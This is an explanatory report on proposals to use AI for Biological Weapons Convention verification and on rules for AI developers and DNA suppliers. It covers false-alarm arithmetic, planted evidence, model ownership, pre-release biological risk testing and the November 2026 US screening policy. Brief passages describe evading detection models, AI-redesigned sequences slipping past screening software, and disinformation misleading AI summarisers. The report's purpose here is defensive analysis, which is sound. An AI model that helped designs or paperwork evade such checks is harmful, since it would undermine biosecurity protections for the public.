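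On 15 December, the only day of the Meeting of States Parties, the United States held a lunchtime side event. The flyer, the U.S. State Department's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is, how it can help against biological threats and what this means for the treaty. The main speaker, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, said AI could improve the yearly confidence-building declarations and help states fill them in, flag worrying research, and strengthen the screening of DNA orders. He said it could also help governments monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and investigate who was responsible.

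DiNanno claimed less for AI than the president had. He said it could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking without mentioning AI. Officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described uses for AI such as drug development and real-time monitoring of pandemics. According to Zanders, the speakers avoided questions from a non-governmental organisation about how to prepare AI for verification, make sure it works and keep states' confidence in it.

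CBW Events also reported that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved, but described DiNanno's presence as a sign of the political attention it was getting. In 29 years of attending BWC meetings, Zanders could recall only three other visits by a US secretary or under secretary of state.

The follow-up in 2026 has consisted of more side events. UNODA (2026) lists one that the State Department organised on 12 February, where industry experts were to discuss how best to use AI. *BWC Industry and AI* (United Nations, 2026) scheduled it for 90 minutes at lunchtime. The latest public step appears to be the August side event with Germany on using AI to implement the treaty.

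The public record consists of a recording and transcript of Trump's speech, DiNanno's remarks, and notices for the events. By January 2026, Zanders had found no official text of the speech, no fact sheet and no published remarks from the other three departments. The United States still had not submitted a working paper on the idea when the Working Group's August session opened.

The administration may also lack the staff to develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that about 30 people worked on biosecurity in the White House at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. At times under Trump, nobody there has worked on it full-time. The small group now responsible includes a part-time employee of RAND and a junior fellow without access to classified information. Other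 departments have their own specialists, but someone has to bring their work together before the United States can put a proposal to 188 other governments.

### What could such a system do?

Arms control researchers have described several uses in more detail than the US government has. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI study (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), concludes that using AI to judge compliance with the BWC remains "largely conceptual". The table lists the data each task would need. Its last two columns give invented examples of an alarm and an innocent explanation for it.

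| Task | Data needed | Possible alarm | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare yearly declarations | Several years of reports, national laws | A laboratory vanishes from a country's report | It closed, or a new official missed it |
| Scan public records | Papers, patents, budgets, purchase notices | A busy laboratory stops publishing | Its grant ended |
| Analyse satellite images | Repeated images of known sites | A guarded new building | A vaccine plant |
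| Detect engineered sequences | Genetic sequences and reference collections | A sequence shows signs of design | Ordinary biotechnology |
| Explain an outbreak | Patient records, pathogen genomes, environmental samples | Cases appear far from where the disease normally occurs | An infected traveller |

The declarations are the easiest place to start because governments already submit them. Some arrive as scanned forms and others as electronic files with long written annexes, so comparing them by hand is slow. Smith and colleagues suggest that a language model could extract the same items from every report, such as the type of facility and the laws that apply to it, and point out changes from year to year. A government could run this check on its own draft before submitting it. The study found that nobody had yet used AI tools to support BWC reporting.

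Comparing reports over time requires an unbroken series, but by mid-2025 only 60 of the 189 states parties had reported every year since 2020. Another 76 had reported in some of those years. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that a system limited to public reports would also miss the majority, which are restricted, and would examine the most open governments most closely. States parties could solve this by giving a system run on their behalf access to the restricted reports.

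Even with access to every report, the software would mainly be comparing a government's statements with its earlier ones. That comparison would not reveal a secret laboratory that the government left out every year. AI may be more useful for helping officials prepare the reports. Smith and colleagues find that states fail to report mostly because they lack staff and continuity, so a tool that helped an official assemble the form could lead to more complete reports, provided that the official still checked the result.

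Public records offer a way to check declarations. The *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article suggests that software could detect a sharp change in a facility's purchases, or a sudden fall in publications from a normally prolific laboratory. This kind of inference worked in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret bomb project after noticing that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. But he knew the field and its leading scientists well. Software that scanned every biology laboratory in the world would find many that were publishing less for ordinary reasons.

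Wealthy and open countries publish far more of this material than others do, so a system might repeatedly flag a Dutch university while missing a military institute that publishes nothing. Smith and colleagues add that the data streams proposed for BWC verification, including social media, preprints and genomic datasets, are incomplete and easy to misread out of context. In its response to Trump's speech, NTI said it was pursuing a pilot to test whether AI can find meaningful signals of illicit work, but it gave no results.

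Satellite images are useful for noticing construction and planning a visit. They are less informative about biology than about nuclear weapons, because a fermenter needs no distinctive building and its contents can't be seen from above. Smith and colleagues cite research on using machine learning to review surveillance video for nuclear safeguards. That video comes from cameras that states have agreed to have inside their nuclear facilities. The BWC has no such cameras, so there is no comparable video for software to review.

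The most informative data are inside the laboratories. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot anomalies in production and predict equipment failures. According to Smith and colleagues, modern laboratories keep digital inventories, entry logs and equipment records that similar software could review. A national regulator could use such software to decide which laboratories to inspect first, which would help the state carry out Article IV. It would do little to reassure other states that suspected the government itself, because that government would control the records.

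### Engineered sequences and suspicious outbreaks

Software that detects genetic engineering looks for patterns in a genetic sequence that evolution is unlikely to have produced. It needs a sequence from either a sample or an order to a DNA supplier. The *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article reports that earlier government research had inferred what DNA sequences do "with useful accuracy", but gives no figures. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* listed a Wired report on the company Radical Numerics. The company says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, but governments would need independent results before relying on that claim.

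A designer who knows that investigators will look for such patterns may try to avoid leaving them. CNTR Monitor, a German publication on arms control research, describes machine learning as promising for identifying who designed a harmful agent, but warns that deliberate design choices could make it less effective. Even a correct result is little evidence of compliance or violation, because engineering an organism can be lawful, as it was when the Stanford and Arc Institute team designed bacteriophages.

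Investigators of an outbreak have to establish whether someone altered the pathogen, whether anyone released it on purpose, and who was responsible. Sequence analysis helps mainly with the first question. It can't settle the second by itself, because an attacker could spread an unaltered natural pathogen, and an engineered one could escape by accident from a laboratory doing legitimate research. To judge whether a release was deliberate, investigators also need to know where and when people fell ill, what they had in common, and which diseases normally occur there. AI could model these patterns faster than people can, but it would still need samples and case data, which may be missing in a country with few laboratories and poor disease records.

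Identifying the culprit is harder still. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US expert panel, concluded that investigators are better at this than they were after the 2001 anthrax letters but still not fully ready for another attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary. The commission thinks AI can help them improve but could also be used to design agents that defeat today's methods.

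### Five illicit facilities among 50,000

All of these tools would be searching for something very rare, which causes problems even for an accurate tool. As an invented example, suppose the world has 50,000 biological facilities, of which 5 are doing illicit weapons work. A tool catches 99 per cent of the illicit facilities and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

It would flag 4.95 of the 5 illicit facilities on average, or nearly all of them. It would also flag 1 per cent of the 49,995 innocent ones, which is about 500. The chance that any particular alarm is correct is therefore:

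4.95 ÷ (4.95 + 499.95) = 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

A laboratory flagged by a tool described as "99 per cent accurate" would almost certainly be innocent, though a minister who heard that figure might assume the opposite. A flag would be more reliable only if the tool very rarely flagged innocent facilities.

| Innocent facilities wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
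|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 500 | About 5 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 50 | About 5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 5 | About 5 | 50% |

The tool would produce almost the same number of false alarms if no illicit facility existed, so a long list of alarms would not be evidence that states were cheating. If each check took one team a week, ten teams would need about a year to check the 505 alarms in the first row, and the BWC has no inspectors to do this work.

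A second, equally accurate check would help if its errors were independent of the first's, leaving about 5 true alarms and 5 false ones. In practice, the same innocent laboratories would probably look suspicious both times. A biodefence institute, for example, may have good reasons to handle dangerous pathogens, publish little and buy specialised safety equipment. If the second check wrongly flagged a fifth of the innocent facilities on the first list, 100 false alarms would remain.

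The detection rate of 99 per cent is also generous, and nobody could confirm it. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool catches at least 99 per cent of illicit facilities, its developers would have to test it on about 300 known examples without missing one. Only a handful of state programmes are well documented, and most of those date from before the internet. Developers could create mock cases, but these would show how well the tool finds what they had imagined, and a government hiding a real programme would try to do something else.

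The tool could still be useful. In the example, it raises the chance that a facility chosen for a closer look is illicit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. An intelligence agency that already suspected a site could reasonably treat an alarm as one more reason to investigate. But it would be far too weak as evidence to justify a public accusation, and if all 505 alarms led to accusations, governments would soon ignore them all.

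### Planted evidence

The calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are accidental, but a hostile government could also try to cause them. *Evidence Poisoning*, an essay by Nico Dekens on open-source investigation that Zanders republished in July 2026, describes how fake or misleading material enters the public record and later looks like evidence. The material may be a forged document, an invented person, or a real photograph with a false date or place.

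Investigators normally trust a claim more when several independent sources support it, but Dekens warns that five sources may turn out to be one source repeated. Suppose a government wants to discredit a vaccine institute in a neighbouring country. It posts a forged purchase order, and a fake former employee confirms it on social media. Several websites rewrite the story, and others translate it. An AI system that collects public information might then report that multiple sources in three languages link the institute to weapons work, although all of them trace back to the forgery. The summary would also read more smoothly than its sources, which makes the weakness harder to see.

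The BWC already has a history of disputed accusations. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) refers to years of Russian disinformation about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The training data of any AI system that learned from the open web would contain many thousands of repetitions of those claims, along with many rebuttals, and comparing the number of each would be a poor way to decide what had happened. Zanders observes that such campaigns sometimes plant material years before the incident it is meant to explain.

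A government violating the convention could use the same methods to appear compliant. It could publish a steady flow of ordinary papers from a weapons laboratory, or use a language model to keep its declarations, budgets and staff lists consistent with one another.

There are partial defences. Dekens recommends tracing each claim to its origin and checking that the person making it exists, and he treats an AI summary only as a lead. The *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article suggests that specialists should regularly try to fool the system. Smith and colleagues discuss shared digital ledgers that could record a time-stamped fingerprint of each official document. Later readers could use the fingerprint to check whether a declaration had been altered, but not whether it was true in the first place.

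### Who would train it and who would own it?

Trump promised a system that everyone can trust. A government accused by an American system would want to know which data the model was trained on, who chose them, and whether US intelligence agencies had contributed any. Few governments would accept being told that this was secret. According to the *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article, states are likely to resist any arrangement that seems to put control in one country or one company.

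Complete openness would also be risky, because a state planning to cheat could run its own paperwork through a published model and adjust the details until the model no longer flagged it. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but an innocent state then couldn't show that the model had made a mistake. A workable compromise might be to publish the types of evidence the system uses and its measured error rates, and to let technical experts from several regions examine the model itself under confidentiality rules. Some information would still leak, since some of those experts would come from governments that others suspect.

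Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, call for purpose-built systems with records that outsiders can audit and continuous human oversight. They think such a system's legitimacy would depend on multilateral cooperation and international standards. Their requirements weigh against adapting a commercial chatbot, whose owner can change it at any time. If a new version of a model clears a laboratory that the old one flagged, states need to know whether the facts changed or only the software. At the December 2025 side event, an Energy Department adviser said that AI tools have a life cycle and that somebody has to keep them reliable as new ones replace them.

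Training data would also affect the results. A model trained mostly on English-language science would assess some countries more accurately than others. If its examples of weapons programmes came mainly from the Soviet Union and Iraq, it would be geared towards detecting large state facilities and might miss a small modern project. Governments would probably disagree about which past cases to include as proven violations, because they still dispute several accusations.

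### What would happen after an alarm?

Suppose one of the five true alarms concerns a defence ministry laboratory, where the system has detected unusual purchases and a sudden halt in publications. The *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article proposes telling the government why the system flagged the laboratory and giving it time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, other states could use the consultations that Article V already provides.

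The ministry replies that the laboratory is developing a vaccine and that the work is confidential. This could be true, but public data can't confirm or refute it. Somebody would have to visit the laboratory, talk to the staff, read the records and perhaps take samples. The treaty gives nobody the right to do this. An AI system would make the absence of inspectors more obvious because it would generate questions that states have no agreed way to answer.

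Inspectors could report that the laboratory's equipment was larger than a vaccine project needed and that two years of records were missing, but governments would still have to judge whether this amounted to a breach and decide what to do about it. They would do so knowing that any permanent member could veto a Security Council investigation. Smith and colleagues point out that the BWC has no agreed procedure for assessing, contesting or acting on an AI-generated analysis. Without one, they argue, AI could increase disagreement. An accused state would be unlikely to trust its accuser's software, and its allies could find reasons to doubt it too.

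In her October 2025 statement to the UN, Lentzos treats AI as a supplement to declarations, consultations and, when necessary, visits. She wants states to decide what verification is for before designing affordable, politically acceptable tools for it, because the purpose affects the design. A system meant to reassure states that others are complying needs good declarations and few false alarms, while one meant to uncover a hidden programme has to tolerate more false alarms and needs inspectors to follow them up. The US proposal does not specify which of these purposes it would serve.

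### Is the political opening worth using?

Lucas Fluegel, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks specialists paid too much attention to such technical questions. He agrees that AI will not solve verification by itself. In December 2025 he argued that Trump's speech mattered mainly because a US president had spoken in favour of verification at all, after more than two decades of American reluctance. He urged diplomats to refer to the speech at their next meeting, even without concrete plans, and then to offer Washington projects that suited its interests. The United States could, for example, supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and preparing their declarations. This would serve Article X and promote American technology abroad.

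Zanders doubts that there was much of an opening. He would have expected a real initiative to come with a concept note, a working paper or an official who could explain it. He waited for the December meetings before giving his opinion, and there he heard an elementary introduction to AI with only weak connections to the treaty. He also noted that Trump had placed the proposal next to an attack on the UN, which was an odd way to invite other countries to cooperate.

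Developments in the year since then support Zanders on verification. Fluegel warned that the administration might drop the commitment if nobody gave it a path forward, and the administration's events have moved towards industry and implementation. But Fluegel's advice does not depend on the verification system being built. Two more American events in 2026 suggest that officials are still interested in AI and the treaty, and help with declarations would be useful whatever Washington's motives. One weakness of his plan, which he does not discuss, is that tools exported to promote one country's technology would be harder for its rivals to accept as a neutral basis for judging compliance.

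Other specialists have taken positions between these two. NTI welcomed the proposal as a promising step, but only as part of a broader strategy with better declarations, a stronger ISU and regular scientific review. It also wants an international process for assessing how each country carries out the treaty, modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. Before Trump spoke, James Revill of UNIDIR had identified the main obstacle as the gap between what is technically possible and what states will accept. He described it in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024), where he also wrote that open-source research and microbial forensics now offer possibilities that negotiators lacked in the 1990s. Zanders counts Revill and Glenn Cross, a former US intelligence official, among the few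 commentators who took up the idea after the speech, combining caution with broad suggestions for how AI might help.

Russia quickly welcomed the initiative. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it "brilliant in itself" and said that Moscow supported it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. He also suggested that states negotiate the proposal and write it into international agreements. Russia and the United States may agree less than they seem to, because the United States has since questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the Working Group's text on verification. Russia could also praise the initiative without committing to anything, since there was no system to accept or refuse. It still blocked the annual meeting on the day of the American side event.

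China's position is less clear. Responsible Statecraft suggested soon after the speech that Beijing's attitude was worth testing, and that it might cooperate more on biological weapons than on nuclear ones. The United States accuses China's military of using AI in suspicious biological research, so Beijing has reason to be wary of an American system for detecting violations. Most other governments stayed silent. Zanders says the speech drew only a few commentaries and thinks the silence probably prompted the December event.

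The most concrete proposal for a next step is the one-year pilot described in the *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article, which states would join voluntarily. The system would use only declarations and public data and release its results as summaries, and states would have a fair chance to respond to anything it flagged. If the 2027 Review Conference creates a new working group on verification, that group could run the pilot. The article proposes judging the pilot by whether declarations became more complete, how many questions states raised and resolved, how many states took part, and whether they found the process fair.

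Those are good measures of whether the system helps governments communicate, but they would not show whether it can detect a violation. The organisers could test this by adding realistic records for fictitious facilities, some innocent and some not, without telling the analysts which was which. They could also plant false reports to see whether the system repeated them. Publishing how many facilities it missed and how many it wrongly flagged would give states their first real evidence of what AI can do for verification. The test would not need an inspectorate or a new treaty.

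## What could governments require of AI developers and DNA suppliers?

A state could set rules for AI developers and DNA suppliers on its own, whereas any verification system would need the agreement of 189 governments. This is because Article IV already obliges each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory. Each state does so "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so it can choose its own legal instrument, such as a law on AI models or conditions on research grants.

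### Article IV as a legal basis

Article IV doesn't specify any technology, so a rule on AI models can implement it as a rule on laboratory security does. The states parties could also agree on a common interpretation without amending the treaty. For example, a Review Conference could declare that the necessary measures include testing the most capable AI models and screening DNA orders. Earlier conferences did something similar when they called for export controls to carry out Article III. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of later agreements about a treaty's meaning. Such a declaration would need consensus but not parliamentary ratification.

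It would still have to settle how much prevention is enough. The International Court of Justice considered a comparable duty in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. It held that states must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, and that a state with more influence over the likely perpetrators must do more. The court warned that it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent. If the same reasoning applied to Article IV, the United States and China would have to do more about AI models than a state with no AI developers.

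### Testing models before release

In a biological risk test, the developer or an outside evaluator gives a model questions and tasks related to biological weapons. They usually test it first without safeguards to find out what it can do, then with safeguards to see how well they work. If the results cross a threshold set in advance, the developer adds protections or delays the release. The leading companies already do this under their own policies. A law could determine who sees the results, who sets the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it.

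The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and sets common rules for AI systems and models, according to a later biotechnology proposal published by the Council of the EU. Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, lists biological weapons among the risks to assess.

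The Act is less suited to biological design tools. A model that only designs proteins is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. Universities create many of these tools, so conditions on research grants may be an easier way to regulate them. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a July 2026 US policy that holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research should take account of AI.

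No US federal policy requires AI companies to test for biological risk. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. The British AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary agreements with companies. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services open to the public that can influence opinion, but they mainly concern the content users see.

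Any legal threshold would depend on tests that are still poor at predicting real harm, as the 2025 novice trial suggested. A threshold based on written tests could restrict a model that adds little danger, or miss one that becomes more useful when connected to a design tool. Regulators could ask developers to test such combinations and repeat the tests after major updates, but would need specialist staff to judge the results.

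### Controlling access to the riskiest models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give users different levels of access. For example, anyone might ask about vaccines and basic biology, while a registered laboratory could get detailed help with the pathogens it has permission to handle. Only a few vetted teams could use the most sensitive design functions, and the developer would keep records of their work. Article 55 could support this arrangement because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks but largely lets them choose how.

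Such controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall the published copies, so a rule must apply before publication to have much effect. The EU exempts open models from some documentation duties but not from its duties on systemic risk, so the developer of a powerful open model must still test it.

A ban on publishing the weights of the riskiest models would protect that point, but it would hurt scientists who rely on open models because they can't afford a commercial service or live where none is available. Such a ban is easier to justify for a narrow set of models with proven dangerous abilities than for open models in general. It would also have to cover most of the leading developers, because users whom one company refuses can turn to another.

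### Limiting sensitive training data

Governments could also restrict the data used to train AI models. Evo 2's developers did this voluntarily when they left some viruses out of its training data. Governments could encourage this by keeping most biological data open but requiring permission to use a small set of results on what makes pathogens more dangerous. Approved researchers could work with those results on a secure computer without downloading them.

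China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding 2024 document, tells developers to exclude sensitive data on biological weapons from training. At a conference session on AI and the BWC, Hong Ping Wei likewise suggested codes of conduct and data controls for people who work on AI, according to an automatically generated summary by Digital Watch. Another speaker, Kavita Berger, said that curators maintain genomic databases less carefully than protein databases. If so, officials would have trouble finding all the sensitive entries.

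Governments already control some biological data for other reasons. In November 2026 China revised its rules on human genetic resources, under which foreign organisations must work with Chinese institutions and obtain approval for joint research, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* reports that American bills introduced in September would treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure. These measures suggest that a state can license access to a defined class of biological data, though they concern people's genetic information and national security rather than pathogen data in AI training.

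Data controls would work best for results that nobody has published yet. Many people already have copies of older data, and they can use it to further train an open model that was built without it. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories also need pathogen data quickly, so a slow approval process could do harm during an outbreak.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening applies later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, so it can catch a dangerous order whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. Suppliers have checked orders voluntarily for years. The chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 drew attention to the risk, and the US government first issued guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The 2023 revision extended the guidance from double-stranded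 DNA to all synthetic genetic material, partly because laboratories can convert one type into another (Federal Register, 2023).

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus for vaccine research. The supplier makes three checks:

1. In the customer check, it confirms who is buying and whether the institution exists and does relevant work.
2. In the sequence check, software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which are associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins.
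3. In the follow-up, a specialist looks into any match and asks about the intended use. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

Most customers never reach the third step, and many who do have a good reason for their order. A sequence check alone would obstruct vaccine research, and an employee misusing a legitimate institution's account would pass a customer check.

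DNA suppliers that screen orders carefully can lose business to those that don't. Jason Gammack, writing as a supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away. He wants binding rules for all suppliers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA suppliers in an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies also stood to benefit, because stronger checks on DNA orders would reduce the pressure on them to prevent every misuse of their own products.

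Screening software also needs maintenance. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned sequences had evaded screening software in computer tests, and companies updated it before the study appeared. The article argues that software that passes a test one year may fail the next, and that somebody has to fund regular updates and make sure suppliers install them.

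### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national DNA screening policy that replaces a 2024 framework. It requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy takes effect in stages until October 2027. The table compares its main provisions with those of the earlier framework, drawing on NTI, Rutgers University's guidance to its researchers and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

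| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest order screened | 200 nucleotides (units of DNA or RNA), with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Its own public statement | Screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plus tests of suppliers |
| Order records | At least three years | At least eight years |
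| Benchtop machines that make DNA | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised, with limited offline use |

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Verified screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve.

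The main weakness is that the rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The executive order of May 2025 that led to the policy was meant to include research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 per cent of human pathogen research in the United States, but the final text only encourages wider application. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but someone planning an attack would look for a supplier that does not.

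Specialists cautiously praised the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw gaps in the minimum length and in the handling of orders spread across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The government encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines. Gronvall also said scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

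Congress could extend the rules to the whole American market. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and have it cover resellers, machine manufacturers and sales to foreign customers. It also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. A statute would be harder to reverse than the current policy, which a future president could revise.

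### Codes of conduct and the Tianjin guidelines

Legal rules usually target companies or institutions, but individual scientists decide what to build and publish. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 offer ten principles for codes of conduct, on matters such as research oversight, training and the publication of results. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed them together. An AI laboratory could use them to require a misuse review before releasing a biological model. At the session summarised by Digital Watch, Una Jakob went further and called for specific standards of behaviour for work that combines AI and biotechnology.

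A code of conduct can influence well-meaning scientists who might otherwise publish a risky tool without thinking about misuse, including those at universities that AI laws do not reach. It will not stop someone who wants to cause harm. It works better if universities and funders use it in training and ask about compliance before they approve a project.

States in the Working Group have disagreed even over whether and how to mention these voluntary guidelines. CBW Events reports that in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. Iran wanted to change "acknowledge" in the draft to "take note". China replied that an earlier text had said "endorse", and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". None of these verbs would oblige a scientist to do anything, so the dispute is a discouraging sign for any attempt to agree on binding AI rules.

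### Adding AI to the yearly declarations

States could also use the confidence-building measures to tell one another how they regulate AI. The form on national laws already lets them report such rules. A new line could cover whether the state requires AI models to be tested for biological risks and DNA orders to be screened, and which authority is responsible. Governments drafting their own rules could then see what others had done and whom to contact.

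Declaring individual models, as states declare laboratories, would be less useful. Developers release models too often for a yearly form to keep up, and a detailed account of dangerous abilities could help people who want to misuse them. Asking states about their laws avoids both problems, though the existence of a law is weak evidence that a state enforces it.

Jenifer Mackby suggested at the same conference session that states update the categories on the forms. She linked this to poor participation, but adding questions could reduce participation further in countries that lack the staff to answer the current ones. Updating the forms could also reopen the argument over other additions, such as Russia's proposal on military laboratories abroad. States can already report AI rules voluntarily, so the countries with the leading developers could do so in their next declarations.

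### Different duties in different countries

The present rules differ a good deal from one jurisdiction to another.

| | Capable AI models | Synthetic DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal duty to test for biological risk; California requires published risk assessments | Binding on federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 |
| European Union | Developers must test for systemic risks and reduce them | Screening duties proposed, but not yet law |
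| United Kingdom | Testing by agreement with developers | Voluntary guidance issued in 2024 |
| China | Security assessment for some public services, mainly about content | Biosecurity Law requires registration of listed equipment and biological materials |

The EU's screening duties are part of its proposed Biotech Act. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains that the proposal also covers benchtop machines and would create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models. The EU's governments have adopted their negotiating position on the first part of the act, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), but the act was still a proposal in October 2026. Austria's regional governments object to giving the Commission more powers at their expense, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Agreement among the convention's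 189 states would presumably be even harder to reach.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bars individuals from buying or holding the equipment and materials on its control list. This is stricter than the American policy in one respect, because it applies regardless of who funds the work. But it is not the same as checking every DNA sequence, and its reach depends on what the authorities put on the list.

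Many other countries have no screening rules. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide show publicly that they screen. Others may screen without advertising it. According to the paper, poorer countries often lack rules because their governments have not yet considered the subject, rather than because they oppose them. This suggests that help with drafting laws and running screening software could achieve more than pressure.

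Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening so that they can sell in the American market. That incentive should work for large exporters, but it is weak for a small company that sells only to local laboratories.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio propose that more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen orders and customers by 2030. If the target applied to 700 suppliers, nearly 140 could still skip the checks, so they also want to keep malicious buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax. This secrecy conflicts with the openness other governments would need to judge whether a country enforces its rules. A state could partly resolve this conflict by publishing its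 laws and overall test results without naming the companies that failed.

### What a shared standard would add

A shared standard under the treaty would set a minimum for every state party. For DNA orders, it could require the customer check, the sequence check and the follow-up, and let governments decide how to enforce them. It could also bring national definitions of a dangerous sequence closer together. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025), a NIST comparison of screening tools, found that tools disagreed partly because they defined a sequence of concern differently. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that if companies keep separate lists, a customer refused by one can try another. With a common minimum, a supplier certified in one country could also sell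 in another without repeating every test.

A standard for AI models would have to be less detailed because the tests are less mature. States could agree that developers should test the most capable models for biological risk before release, tell their government the results and apply safeguards in proportion to the danger. A government without its own AI developers would benefit from knowing that someone had tested the models its citizens use, and would benefit more from seeing a summary of the results.

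The main objection comes from states that fear losing access to technology, as in the dispute over Article X. They could see customer checks as a new form of export licence, with private companies making the decision. A scientist at a little-known university might wait weeks for an order that a famous university gets in days, and a laboratory in a country under sanctions might never pass the checks. Access controls on AI models could cause the same problem, and some companies already exclude whole countries.

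These fears are reasonable, but they bear more on how states design the checks than on whether to have them. A shared standard could require suppliers to explain refusals, answer within a fixed time and let customers appeal. National authorities could register legitimate laboratories so that foreign suppliers could recognise them, and states could offer free screening software as assistance under Article X. Without a common standard, importing countries would still face American and European checks but would have no say in the rules.

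## Should AI-enabled biological risks be handled in another forum?

A shared standard under the treaty would need the agreement of all 189 states parties, and some diplomats wonder whether to try elsewhere. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reports that individual delegates at the August session murmured that "a different forum" might do more to control biological weapons, though no delegation has proposed using one. The idea will gain support if the Working Group fails next week, which Bencini warned could make the whole process implode.

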